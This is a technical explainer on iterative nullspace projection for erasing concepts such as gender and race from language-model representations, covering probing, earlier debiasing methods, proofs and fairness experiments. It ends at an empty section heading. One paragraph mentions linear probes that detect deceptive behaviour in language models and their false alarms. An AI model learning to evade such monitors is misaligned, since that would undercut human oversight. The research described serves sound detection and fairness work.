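# Iterative nullspace projection (INLP): removing concepts from representations and estimating their effect on predictions

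## Embeddings, linear classifiers and earlier attempts to remove gender

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a procedure for removing a chosen property, such as gender, from the vectors that language models use to represent text. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors, projected the vectors so that the classifier could no longer do so, and repeated both steps with new classifiers until none could predict the property. They mainly wanted to improve fairness, by producing word vectors without gender stereotypes and classifiers that ignore a person's race or gender. Researchers soon also used the method to estimate how much a model relies on a property, by comparing the model's predictions before and after removal. This inference fails when the property is correlated with others that also affect the prediction.

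Researchers call a labelled property of this kind a concept, or a protected attribute when the aim is fairness. The main task is what the model is meant to predict, such as a person's profession from a biography.

### Vectors and linear classifiers

A representation, or embedding, is the vector (list of numbers) by which a model encodes an input. Systems such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. A neural network that processes whole sentences also produces representations at each of its internal layers. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a human reader, but the positions of vectors relative to each other often do. Words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, and the difference between two vectors often corresponds to a relation between the words. In a word2vec embedding of Google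 News articles, with 300 numbers per word, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

A linear classifier is one of the simplest ways to predict a concept from such a vector. It has a weight vector w, with one weight for each coordinate. To score a vector x, it multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the products, which gives the dot product w · x. If there are two classes, it predicts one when the score is above a threshold and the other when it is below. The decision depends only on how far x extends in the direction of w. With more than two classes, the classifier has a weight vector for each class, stacked as the rows of a matrix W, and predicts the class with the highest score.

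### Rowspace, nullspace and orthogonal projection

The rowspace of W contains every vector that one can build by scaling and adding its rows. The nullspace contains every vector x for which Wx = 0, in other words every vector at right angles to all the rows. Any vector splits in exactly one way into a rowspace part and a nullspace part, and only the rowspace part affects the scores. Orthogonal projection onto the nullspace deletes the rowspace part and keeps the rest. For a single weight vector the formula is

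x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose w is the vector (1, 1). The rowspace is the diagonal line through the origin along w, and the nullspace is the line through the origin perpendicular to it. If the threshold is zero, the nullspace is also the classifier's decision boundary. A word at (3, 1) scores 4 and a word at (−1, −3) scores −4, so the classifier puts them in opposite classes. Projection moves each point parallel to w until it reaches the nullspace, and both words land on (1, −1), where the score is 0. A third word at (2, −4), which scored −2, lands on (3, −3) and stays distinct from the other two. Projection therefore removes all differences along w while keeping those perpendicular to it. It also moves each point the shortest possible distance to the nullspace, because the shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right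 angle.

One projection reduces a 300-dimensional space to 299 dimensions, so the same concept can still be encoded in many other directions. A two-dimensional drawing doesn't show this, because there one projection leaves only a line.

### Probing

Classifiers of this sort were already a standard tool for studying what representations contain. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a model's representations while the model itself stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the "linear classifier probe" to study a network's layers, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces similar work on word embeddings back to 2015. If a probe accurately predicts part of speech for words it was not trained on, then part of speech can be read out of the vectors. Researchers need to compare the probe's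 accuracy with a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A network with random weights provides a stricter baseline, because a probe can decode a good deal even from random features. A powerful probe may also memorise its training words, though a linear probe is less likely to. Even with these controls, high accuracy shows only that the information is available and not, as Belinkov stresses, whether the model uses it.

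Linear probes are still used on current language models, with much the same strengths and weaknesses. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) study probes for deceptive behaviour and note that earlier ones picked up spurious correlations and raised false alarms on honest answers. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests stayed about as accurate when applied to a model's successors, but in an independent set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

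### A gender direction built from word pairs

A system built on word vectors can use any information that a probe can read from them. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) imagined a search engine ranking two student web pages that differ only in the names John and Mary. An embedding that places computing terms closer to male names would rank John's page higher. The Google News embedding produced the analogy in the paper's title. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, later warned that the usual handling of analogies had exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others. Bolukbasi and colleagues note in their own appendix that the standard solver cannot return the word it started from, so "computer programmer" was not an eligible answer for the woman. They also found evidence of bias that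 did not depend on analogies, as the position of occupation words between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with the number of crowd workers who called each occupation stereotyped.

To find a gender direction, the team took ten word pairs, including she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have several senses (one can "man" a station). The team therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction accounted for most of the variance, and they took it as the gender direction, g.

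The removal had two steps. The first, "neutralise", removed the component along g from each gender-neutral word's vector and rescaled the result to length one. The projection is the one described above, with g in place of the classifier's weights. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. The second step, "equalise", adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", was equally far from both.

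This worked by the team's own measures. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies stereotypical in the original embedding, compared with 6% in the treated one. The female counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described a subtler problem, which they named indirect bias, in which two neutral words are close because both carry the same gender association. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations at the softball end of the softball-football axis, although "bookkeeper" still was. They had no ground truth for how much of such a similarity is due to gender, so they could offer only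 examples like this as evidence of improvement.

### Adversarial removal

Another line of work let the training data determine what to remove. In adversarial training, an encoder turns the input into a vector, one classifier predicts the main task from that vector, and a second classifier, the adversary, is trained to predict the protected attribute from it. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017) formulates this as a game among the three, in which the encoder is trained to make the first classifier accurate and the adversary inaccurate. A common implementation, from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), places a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −λ on its way back, so corrections that would have improved the adversary's predictions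 change the encoder in the opposite direction, with λ setting the strength.

Even when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, a newly trained classifier may still recover the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets for main tasks such as predicting whether the writer had used a positive or a negative emoji, and balanced the data so that guessing the attribute would succeed half the time. Their race labels were a proxy derived from dialect and location. Without an adversary, a classifier recovered race from the sentiment encoder's vectors with 64.5% accuracy. When the encoder was trained with an adversary, the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same tweets.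 The attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once, but no variant removed all of the protected information. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, and with ten the main task failed to train.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) later weakened part of this evidence. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, which Elazar co-wrote, they tested the attackers for gender and age on new collections of text. Most of the attackers dropped to roughly chance accuracy, which suggests that they had relied on patterns peculiar to the original sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they regarded their findings as separate from the main claim that adversarial training does not always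 remove the attribute. Adversarial training also has practical drawbacks. *BLIND* (2022), a later paper on bias removal, describes it as highly unstable. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that it needs a main task to train on, which makes it a poor fit for an existing word embedding.

### Gender after debiasing

Projection remained the natural tool for word embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) asked how much gender it had removed. They examined the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had treated, along with GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch in 2018 to push gender into one coordinate that users can then drop. Both methods define bias by a word's position along a gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg objected that removing this direction changes where "nurse" lies relative to "she", but hardly changes where it lies relative to "receptionist"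 or "caregiver", so words with the same stereotype stay close together.

In the first test, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words gendered by definition, and used a standard algorithm to sort these words' treated vectors into two clusters without labels. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. They also correlated each word's original bias with the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally been male-biased.

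| Test | Google News embedding | After Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender (chance: 50%) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words (chance: 50%) | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of original bias with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

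Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three psychology-inspired association tests by Caliskan and colleagues, using first names such as Amy and John to represent the two genders. Female names were still associated with family and the arts, and male names with careers, mathematics and science. The association was statistically significant in all six comparisons.

Clusters that match gender 92.5% of the time strongly suggest that the vectors still encode gender, but the results have limits. The first two tests used the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, where any remaining gender information is easiest to find. The classifier was non-linear, so its success does not prove that a linear one would have succeeded. Some words are also close for legitimate reasons. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had remarked, but their meanings are also related. Gonen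 and Goldberg described the practical risk of leaving gender information in the vectors. A program that screens résumés could discriminate without the word "she" by learning to prefer one set of stereotyped words to another.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves a theorem that offers a likely explanation, although it seems at first to support projection. Word2vec and GloVe vectors approximately encode a table of how strongly each word is associated with each other word in the training text. A word counts as unbiased with respect to a pair such as "man" and "woman" if its table entries for those two words are equal. Under idealised conditions, with the table reproduced exactly, the entries are equal precisely when the word's vector is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". Projecting out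 the differences for a list of pairs therefore makes every word outside the list unbiased with respect to all of those pairs.

But the guarantee covers only the word pairs on the list. The difference between "policeman" and "policewoman" may point in a different direction from the difference between "man" and "woman", so a word can be neutral for one pair and biased for the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this is why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with a handful of pairs. The guarantee also requires removing the whole space that the differences span, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed only its main direction.

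Projection therefore had two weaknesses. People chose the directions by hand, using word pairs they thought of, so any trace of gender that those pairs missed was likely to survive. Projection also removed too few directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed one, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues found gender spread over "dozens to hundreds" of mutually perpendicular directions, many without an obvious meaning like the step from "he" to "she".

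## The algorithm and what it guarantees

INLP keeps the projection step that Bolukbasi and colleagues used but replaces their word pairs with labelled examples. The user supplies vectors, each labelled with its value for the concept, and INLP trains linear classifiers on them to find the directions to remove.

### Linear guarding

Ravfogel and colleagues define their goal for a set X of vectors x₁, …, xₘ, each with d coordinates and a label zᵢ that takes one of k values. X is guarded for the labels, with respect to a family of classifiers, if no classifier in the family predicts zᵢ from xᵢ better than guessing the majority class. X is linearly guarded if this holds for all linear classifiers. A guarding function g turns X into a guarded set. For example, if 60% of the vectors have the label "male", no linear classifier may exceed 60% accuracy on the vectors g(x). Sending every vector to zero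 would also satisfy this definition, so the researchers add the informal aim that g should harm the main task as little as possible.

Taken literally, the definition is very strict when two classes are equally common. A linear classifier splits the space at a threshold along one direction. If no split gives more than 50% accuracy, every split must leave equal shares of both classes on each side, and two distributions that agree on every split are identical (the Cramér–Wold theorem). No classifier of any kind could then tell the classes apart. INLP doesn't meet this strict standard, since non-linear classifiers still recover gender from its output. In practice, linear classifiers produced by ordinary training do no better than guessing on that output.

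When one class is much larger than the other, the same definition can be too lenient. Suppose 900 people belong to group A and 100 to group B, and the representation is a single number, which is 1 for 45 people in A and 30 in B and 0 for everyone else. Guessing A every time is right for 90% of people, and no classifier using this number can do better, because A is the majority at both values. Yet the number still carries information about the group, since members of B are six times as likely as members of A to have a 1.

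Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) later proposed a definition in *LEACE* based on loss, the penalty that a classifier minimises in training. A representation is linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, whichever convex loss is used. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean vector. The example above fails this test because the means are 0.05 for A and 0.3 for B.

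### The loop

INLP produces a guarding function of the form g(x) = Px, where P is a projection matrix. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W₀, to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Compute the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of W₀.
3. Apply this projection to all the vectors.
4. Train a new classifier, W₁, on the projected vectors, project onto its nullspace as well, and continue until a new classifier's accuracy is close to the majority rate.

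The result is the product of all the projections, with the first one on the right:

P = P_N(Wₘ) … P_N(W₁) P_N(W₀)

Each projection disables only the classifier it came from, which now makes the same prediction for every input. The next classifier trains on vectors that no longer vary along the removed directions, so it has to find new ones. At the end, the user discards the classifiers and keeps P, which can be applied to new vectors without labels.

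INLP can use any linear classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues used logistic regression and linear support vector machines (SVMs), which fit the boundary with the widest gap, or margin, between the classes. They note that the method extends easily to a continuous concept by replacing the classifier with a linear regression.

### Four points, two rounds

In a small example of the loop, class A consists of the points (1, 3) and (1, −1), and class B of (−1, 1) and (−1, −3). The vertical axis is the boundary with the widest margin, so the SVM has weight vector (1, 0) and classifies all four points correctly.

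The first projection sets the first coordinate to zero. The second coordinates are still 3 and −1 for class A and 1 and −3 for class B. From lowest to highest, the classes alternate B, A, B, A, so no threshold separates them. But predicting A above a threshold of 2 or −2 gets three of the four points right, or 75% compared with 50% for guessing, so the points are not yet linearly guarded. A second classifier can only use the second coordinate, and projecting along (0, 1) moves all four points to the origin. They are now linearly guarded, but only because no information is left in them. A single projection along a different direction would have guarded them and kept one dimension.

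The example also shows a weakness in stopping by accuracy. After the first projection, flipping the vertical axis swaps the two classes, so logistic regression places its threshold at 0. It then gets the points at 3 and −3 right and the other two wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, so a loop that stops at the majority rate would stop after one round, even though a linear classifier with 75% accuracy exists. The stopping rule misses that classifier because it checks only the one that training found, while the definition covers every linear classifier.

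Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* why one SVM projection is rarely enough. When two classes are separable, the SVM's direction depends only on points at the outer edge of each class. After the projection, no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but that is true even if the best one misclassifies only a single point, so the remaining points may still be easy to tell apart. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that INLP generally needs 10 to 15 rounds for gender in word embeddings.

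### Why later rounds do not undo earlier ones

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in the two-class case, the weight vectors from different rounds are at right angles to each other, which prevents a second projection from bringing back what the first one removed.

Let w₀ and w₁ be the weight vectors from the first two rounds. After the first projection, every training vector is perpendicular to w₀. The vector w₁ is the sum of a part along w₀ and a part perpendicular to it, and the part along w₀ adds zero to every score. Classifier training usually includes regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. A nonzero part along w₀ would increase this penalty without improving the fit, so the best classifier has none, and w₀ · w₁ = 0.

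The published proof reaches the same result without a penalty. It assumes a convex loss and a classifier that starts from the zero vector and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example by adding a multiple of that example's vector. All the training vectors lie in the nullspace of w₀, and sums and multiples of vectors in a nullspace stay in it, so w₁ lies there too. If w₁ instead started with a random component along w₀, training would never change that component.

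The other guarantees follow from the right angles. Let u₀ and u₁ be the two weight vectors scaled to length one. The first projection is P₀ = I − u₀u₀ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and u₀u₀ᵀ is the matrix that picks out a vector's component along u₀. Multiplying the two projections gives

P₁P₀ = I − u₀u₀ᵀ − u₁u₁ᵀ + (u₁ · u₀) u₁u₀ᵀ

The last term is zero because u₁ · u₀ = 0. Swapping the two projections leaves the remaining terms unchanged, so the projections commute (P₁P₀ = P₀P₁).

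It follows that P is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Products of projections often lack this property. In the plane, projecting the point (1, 0) onto the horizontal axis leaves it in place, and projecting it onto the diagonal then moves it to (½, ½). Repeating both steps gives (¼, ¼), and each repetition after that halves the coordinates again. When the projections commute, P₁P₀P₁P₀ can be rearranged as P₁P₁P₀P₀, which equals P₁P₀.

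P therefore also maps every vector into the intersection of all the nullspaces. P₁ acts last, so the result lies in the nullspace of w₁, and because the order makes no difference, it also lies in the nullspace of w₀. P leaves any vector already in both nullspaces unchanged. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Projector* gives this as a general rule for any two commuting projections. In INLP, all the classifiers therefore stay disabled at once. If w₁ were not perpendicular to w₀, moving points along w₁ would change their scores under w₀, and the first classifier would regain some of its accuracy.

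Actual training meets the conditions of the proof only approximately, and rounding errors accumulate in a long product of matrices. The team's implementation therefore avoids the product and uses a formula from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel:

N(w₀) ∩ … ∩ N(wₙ) = N(R₀ + … + Rₙ)

Here N(wᵢ) is the nullspace of wᵢ, and Rᵢ is the orthogonal projection onto its rowspace. To see why the formula holds, let R be the sum of the Rᵢ. For any vector x, xᵀRx is the sum of the squared lengths of x's components in the rowspaces. If Rx = 0, this sum is zero, so every component is zero and x lies in every nullspace. After each round, the program adds the new Rᵢ to the sum, computes the projection onto the nullspace of the total, and applies it to the original vectors, not the already projected ones. The result is a true projection onto the intersection of the nullspaces even if the weight vectors are not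 exactly perpendicular.

Ravfogel and colleagues also limit how far one round can distort the space. Let d be the distance between two vectors x and x′ before projection along a unit vector u, and d′ the distance afterwards. Then

(d − d′)² ≤ (u · x − u · x′)²

Two vectors with the same score along u therefore stay the same distance apart. In the four-point example, (1, 3) and (1, −1) are 4 apart before and after the first projection. The distance between (1, 3) and (−1, 1) shrinks from about 2.83 to 2. This change of about 0.83 is within the bound, which is 2 for this pair.

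The team concludes that the projection affects only the parts of the vectors that encode the protected attribute, which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. The bound confines the change to differences along u, but that direction may also carry other information. In the example, the second coordinate helped to separate the classes and was also the only thing that distinguished the two members of class A. The bound also covers only a single round, and losses from successive rounds add up.

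### Dimensions lost and when to stop

With two classes, each round removes one direction, so if the vectors originally span r dimensions, at least r − n remain after n rounds. With k classes, a round can remove up to k directions, one for each weight vector.

The number of directions removed grows quickly for concepts with many classes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied INLP to BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context by 768 numbers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the study. The table shows how many directions each study removed, with the number of rounds in brackets.

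| Concept | Classes | Elazar and colleagues | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 41 | 738 (18) | 779 (19) |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 45 | 585 (13) | 765 (17) |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 (22) | 240 (20) |

These totals are the number of rounds multiplied by the number of classes, so they are upper limits. A 768-dimensional space can't lose 779 independent directions. Even so, very little of the original space can have remained in the largest cases. The two teams also needed different numbers of rounds for the same concepts and model, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors in INLP.

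The published algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input. Elazar and colleagues instead ran it until the latest classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of the majority rate on development data, which are held out from training. Held-out data are essential because a linear classifier in d dimensions can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points line up in a special way. With a small training set, it would therefore fit even random labels, and a rule based on training accuracy would keep deleting directions long after the real signal had gone.

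### Partial least squares and the number of rounds

INLP resembles partial least squares (PLS), an older regression method that also finds directions one at a time. PLS condenses many variables into a few components that are informative about a target. Each component is a weighted sum of the original variables, with a weight vector of length one. The weights maximize the component's covariance with the target, subject to the component being orthogonal to the earlier ones (*Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution*, 2023).

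PLS keeps the directions it finds, whereas INLP discards them. The two methods also choose directions differently. For the four points, covariance with the class label is greatest along (1, 1), the direction from the mean of class B to the mean of class A. But the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which belong to different classes, both score 0 along it. The SVM's direction, (1, 0), classifies every point correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues call PLS less suited to classification in this sense.

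However, the best direction for prediction is not always the best one to remove. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) treat removal as a game in which one player picks a projection to maximize the other's loss, and the other then trains the best linear predictor on what remains. INLP instead finds the best predictor in each round and deletes its direction. They prove that this is optimal if the predictor uses the covariance objective of partial least squares (PLS), but with linear regression, INLP generally removes more directions than necessary. In their classification experiments, they always found a single direction whose removal was enough, while INLP needed several.

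Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the reason with an example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. S is a random number whose sign determines the label, and N is unrelated noise. If the representation is (S, N), a least-squares predictor uses only the first coordinate, and one round removes S completely. If the representation is instead (S + N, N), it contains the same information, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives S. The best predictor does this subtraction, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). Projection removes that direction and keeps the perpendicular one, (1, 1), along which the score is S + 2N. This score still correlates with S, so a second round removes it, and nothing is left. Deleting only the first coordinate would have removed all information about the label, because N is unrelated to it.

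The concept is a single number in both versions, but INLP takes one round in the first and two in the second. In the second version, a linear predictor explains about 64% of the label's variance before the first round and 13% after it, so a loose stopping rule might stop INLP after one round. The number of rounds therefore depends on how the coordinates mix the concept with other information, the penalty, and the stopping rule. When Ravfogel and colleagues reported that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions, they were counting the directions that INLP removed, which may be many more than the concept requires.

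Jin and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations with limited data. Their target was an angle, encoded by its sine and cosine, and each representation had four coordinates, two of them noise. Every round removed two directions. With 4,000 examples and no mixing, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. When they mixed the coordinates by adding the noise to the other two, it took 5.75 rounds on average, with a cap of eight, although two rounds should exhaust a space of four dimensions. This version multiplied the successive projections, as the plain description of INLP suggests, so it could return to directions it had already removed. Using the intersection of the nullspaces, as Ravfogel and colleagues do in their code, prevents this. With only 500 examples and no mixing, 9 of the 20 runs went on to a second round.

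### Placing the projection before a network's last layer

Word embeddings can be projected directly. To make a neural classifier ignore a protected attribute, Ravfogel and colleagues insert the projection just before the final layer. Many classification networks have the form f(x) = W · enc(x), where enc is the encoder and W is a linear layer that predicts the main task. The team first trains the whole network on the main task in the usual way. It then computes enc(x) for the training examples and runs INLP on these vectors with the protected attribute as the concept, which gives P. Finally it freezes the encoder and retrains only the last layer on the projected vectors. The new classifier is

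f′(x) = W′ · P · enc(x)

The last layer is retrained because the old one may have relied on directions that P removes. The projection comes just before this layer because INLP protects only against linear classifiers. A non-linear layer after the projection might recover the attribute, but the last layer is linear, so it can't recover the attribute any better than the linear classifiers that already fail on the projected representations. The projection doesn't slow the network down, since W′ and P can be multiplied into one matrix in advance. Unlike adversarial training, the procedure leaves the encoder unchanged.

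Ravfogel and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as oblivious to the protected attribute. They caution that this differs from other notions of fairness, such as equal success rates for different groups, although the two often go together. Their code repository, *nullspace projection* (2020), includes a ready-made projection for BERT, computed with 300 rounds of INLP on a collection of online biographies. Users apply it after layer 12, the last layer of the BERT version the team used, and must retrain the linear layer that follows. In the repository's guidelines, the team asks users not to treat the released vectors as gender-neutral, because it used one simple definition of gender association and a limited set of tests.

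### Fitting each classifier within one main-task class

Guarding can hold for a whole dataset but fail within part of it. Suppose female nurses score higher than male nurses along some direction, while female surgeons score lower than male surgeons by the same amount. The two differences can cancel out in the full dataset, so that a linear classifier cannot predict gender from this direction, although it can among the nurses alone. This matters because common fairness measures compare people within a class, for example by checking whether a classifier correctly identifies male and female nurses equally often.

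Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used a variant of INLP in their fairness experiments. In each round they picked one main-task class at random, such as a profession, and trained the concept classifier only on the examples in that class. They then applied the projection to all the vectors. The biographies cover 28 professions, so 300 rounds average about 11 per profession. The argument for right angles still applies, since the examples in any one class lie in the nullspaces of all the earlier classifiers.

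A gender classifier trained on all professions at once can use signs of nursing as a clue that someone is a woman, and projecting out that clue would hurt performance on the main task. The variant trains each classifier on a single profession, where the clue is useless because everyone shares it.

For the same reason, guarding each class separately does not guard the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, 90% of the nurses are women, 90% of the surgeons are men, and the representation encodes only profession. Within either profession, no classifier can predict gender better than by guessing the majority. Across both, a classifier that predicts "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A representation that is useful for predicting profession can't avoid this, because whenever professions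 differ in their share of women, anything that reveals a person's profession also reveals something about their gender.

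## Removing gender and race from word embeddings and classifiers

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on removing gender from word embeddings, a problem Gonen and Goldberg had left open, and then on classifiers that predict sentiment or profession.

### Labels from "he" and "she"

The first experiment used GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. INLP needs labelled examples, so the team computed labels from the vectors. They subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and measured each word's component in the resulting direction. The 7,500 words furthest towards "he" formed the male-biased class, and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" formed the female-biased class. Another 7,500 words, with a component smaller than 0.03, formed the neutral class. The team held back 30% of the words for testing and ran 35 rounds of INLP with a linear SVM that distinguished the three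 classes.

Before INLP, a linear SVM separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, because the he–she direction separates the two classes by construction. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so plenty of non-linear gender information remained. The kind of non-linear SVM that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

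The team tested whether INLP succeeded only because it removed more directions than earlier methods. They compared ten rounds of INLP with the removal of ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between two words such as "mother" and "father". A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP and only to 80.7% with the word pairs. The comparison favours INLP somewhat, because INLP learned from the same kind of labels that the test used. A three-class classifier can also remove up to three directions per round, so ten rounds may have removed more than ten directions.

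One of the ten pairs was "she" and "he", so this removal deleted the direction that had defined the labels, yet a linear classifier still recovered them 80.7% of the time. Many other directions must therefore correlate with a word's position between "he" and "she". Ravfogel and colleagues think INLP probably removes the he–she direction early and then finds these others, which people would struggle to think of.

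The labels also limit what the experiment can show, because they come from the he–she direction. INLP is not trained to remove gender associations that don't appear along that direction, and the test can't detect them. A word can also lie far towards "she" either because it refers to a woman, like "queen", or because of a stereotype, like "nurse", and the labels don't distinguish the two. Bolukbasi and colleagues had exempted words that are gendered by definition, but INLP projects every vector, so first names lost much of their gender. The nearest neighbour of "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and that of "Sophia" from "Anna" to "Hagia". This may suit a program that screens job applications, but translation requires the information that "queen" is feminine.

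### Clusters, associations and neighbours

Ravfogel and colleagues then repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. They sorted strongly biased words into two clusters and compared the clusters with the gender labels using the V-measure, which is 100% for a perfect match and 0% if the clusters carry no information about gender. INLP reduced the V-measure from 100% to 0.31%. Earlier debiasing methods had left the male-biased and female-biased words largely in separate clusters.

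In the three word-association tests, male and female first names no longer differed significantly after INLP in their association with career and family, with mathematics and art, or with science and art (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). However, INLP had removed much of the gender information from the names, so these associations could disappear even if "career" and "family" kept their stereotyped positions relative to other words.

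Bias by neighbours changed much less. Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, a slightly smaller drop than Gonen and Goldberg had measured for Bolukbasi and colleagues' method on a different embedding. Some of the remaining correlation may only reflect related meanings. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of "chemist", which may stay close to other scientific words that leaned male before INLP. These remaining clusters may also help explain the neural network's 85.0% accuracy, since a non-linear classifier can learn which regions contain mostly male-biased words even if no single direction separates them from the rest.

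The projection did little visible damage to ordinary meanings. In a random sample of 40 words, most kept similar neighbours, and "lawyers" was still closest to "attorneys", "lawyer" and "attorney". On SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation with those ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Three other tests of similarity or relatedness improved by between 0.044 and 0.104. The team found these improvements surprising, because a projection can only delete information. They suggested that many words have a large gender component that does not affect human judgements of similarity, but did not test the idea.

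### The true-positive-rate gap

For classifiers, the team measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap, following De-Arteaga and colleagues, who had studied gender bias in predicting professions. The true positive rate for a class is the share of its members that the classifier identifies correctly. If Y is a person's true class, Ŷ the predicted class and Z the protected attribute, then

TPR(z, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y)

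Gap(z, y) = TPR(z, y) − TPR(z′, y)

where z and z′ are the two values of the attribute. If a classifier recognises 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.2 in favour of men. To summarise many professions in one number, the team squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root. Squaring prevents a gap in favour of men in one profession from cancelling a gap in favour of women in another, and it gives large gaps extra weight.

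### Race and sentiment in tweets

The first classifier predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad, using tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's study of adversarial training. The protected attribute was whether the tweet resembled African American English or Standard American English, as a proxy for race. DeepMoji, a network trained on millions of tweets to predict their emojis, encoded each tweet, and a network with one hidden layer made the prediction from that encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the hidden layer and retrained the last layer.

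The two sentiments and the two dialects were equally common overall, but the team varied how often each sentiment appeared in each dialect. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English.

| Measure | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.6 | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before INLP | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy after | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
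| Gap before INLP | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gap after | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Without INLP, both accuracy and the gap grew with the imbalance, presumably because dialect became a better clue to sentiment. At a ratio of 0.8, guessing from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time. Removing this clue should lower accuracy somewhat, but at 0.7 and 0.8, INLP lowered it to about 0.66, well below the 0.75 the classifier achieved on balanced data, where dialect is no help. INLP therefore probably removed information about sentiment as well.

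The loss of accuracy depends on how many rounds are run. At a ratio of 0.8, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap but hardly reduced accuracy, and after that both fell further. The figures in the table seem to come from a later point, since accuracy there is 0.67. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their number of rounds as somewhat arbitrary and suggest that users choose it based on how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

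### Gender and profession in biographies

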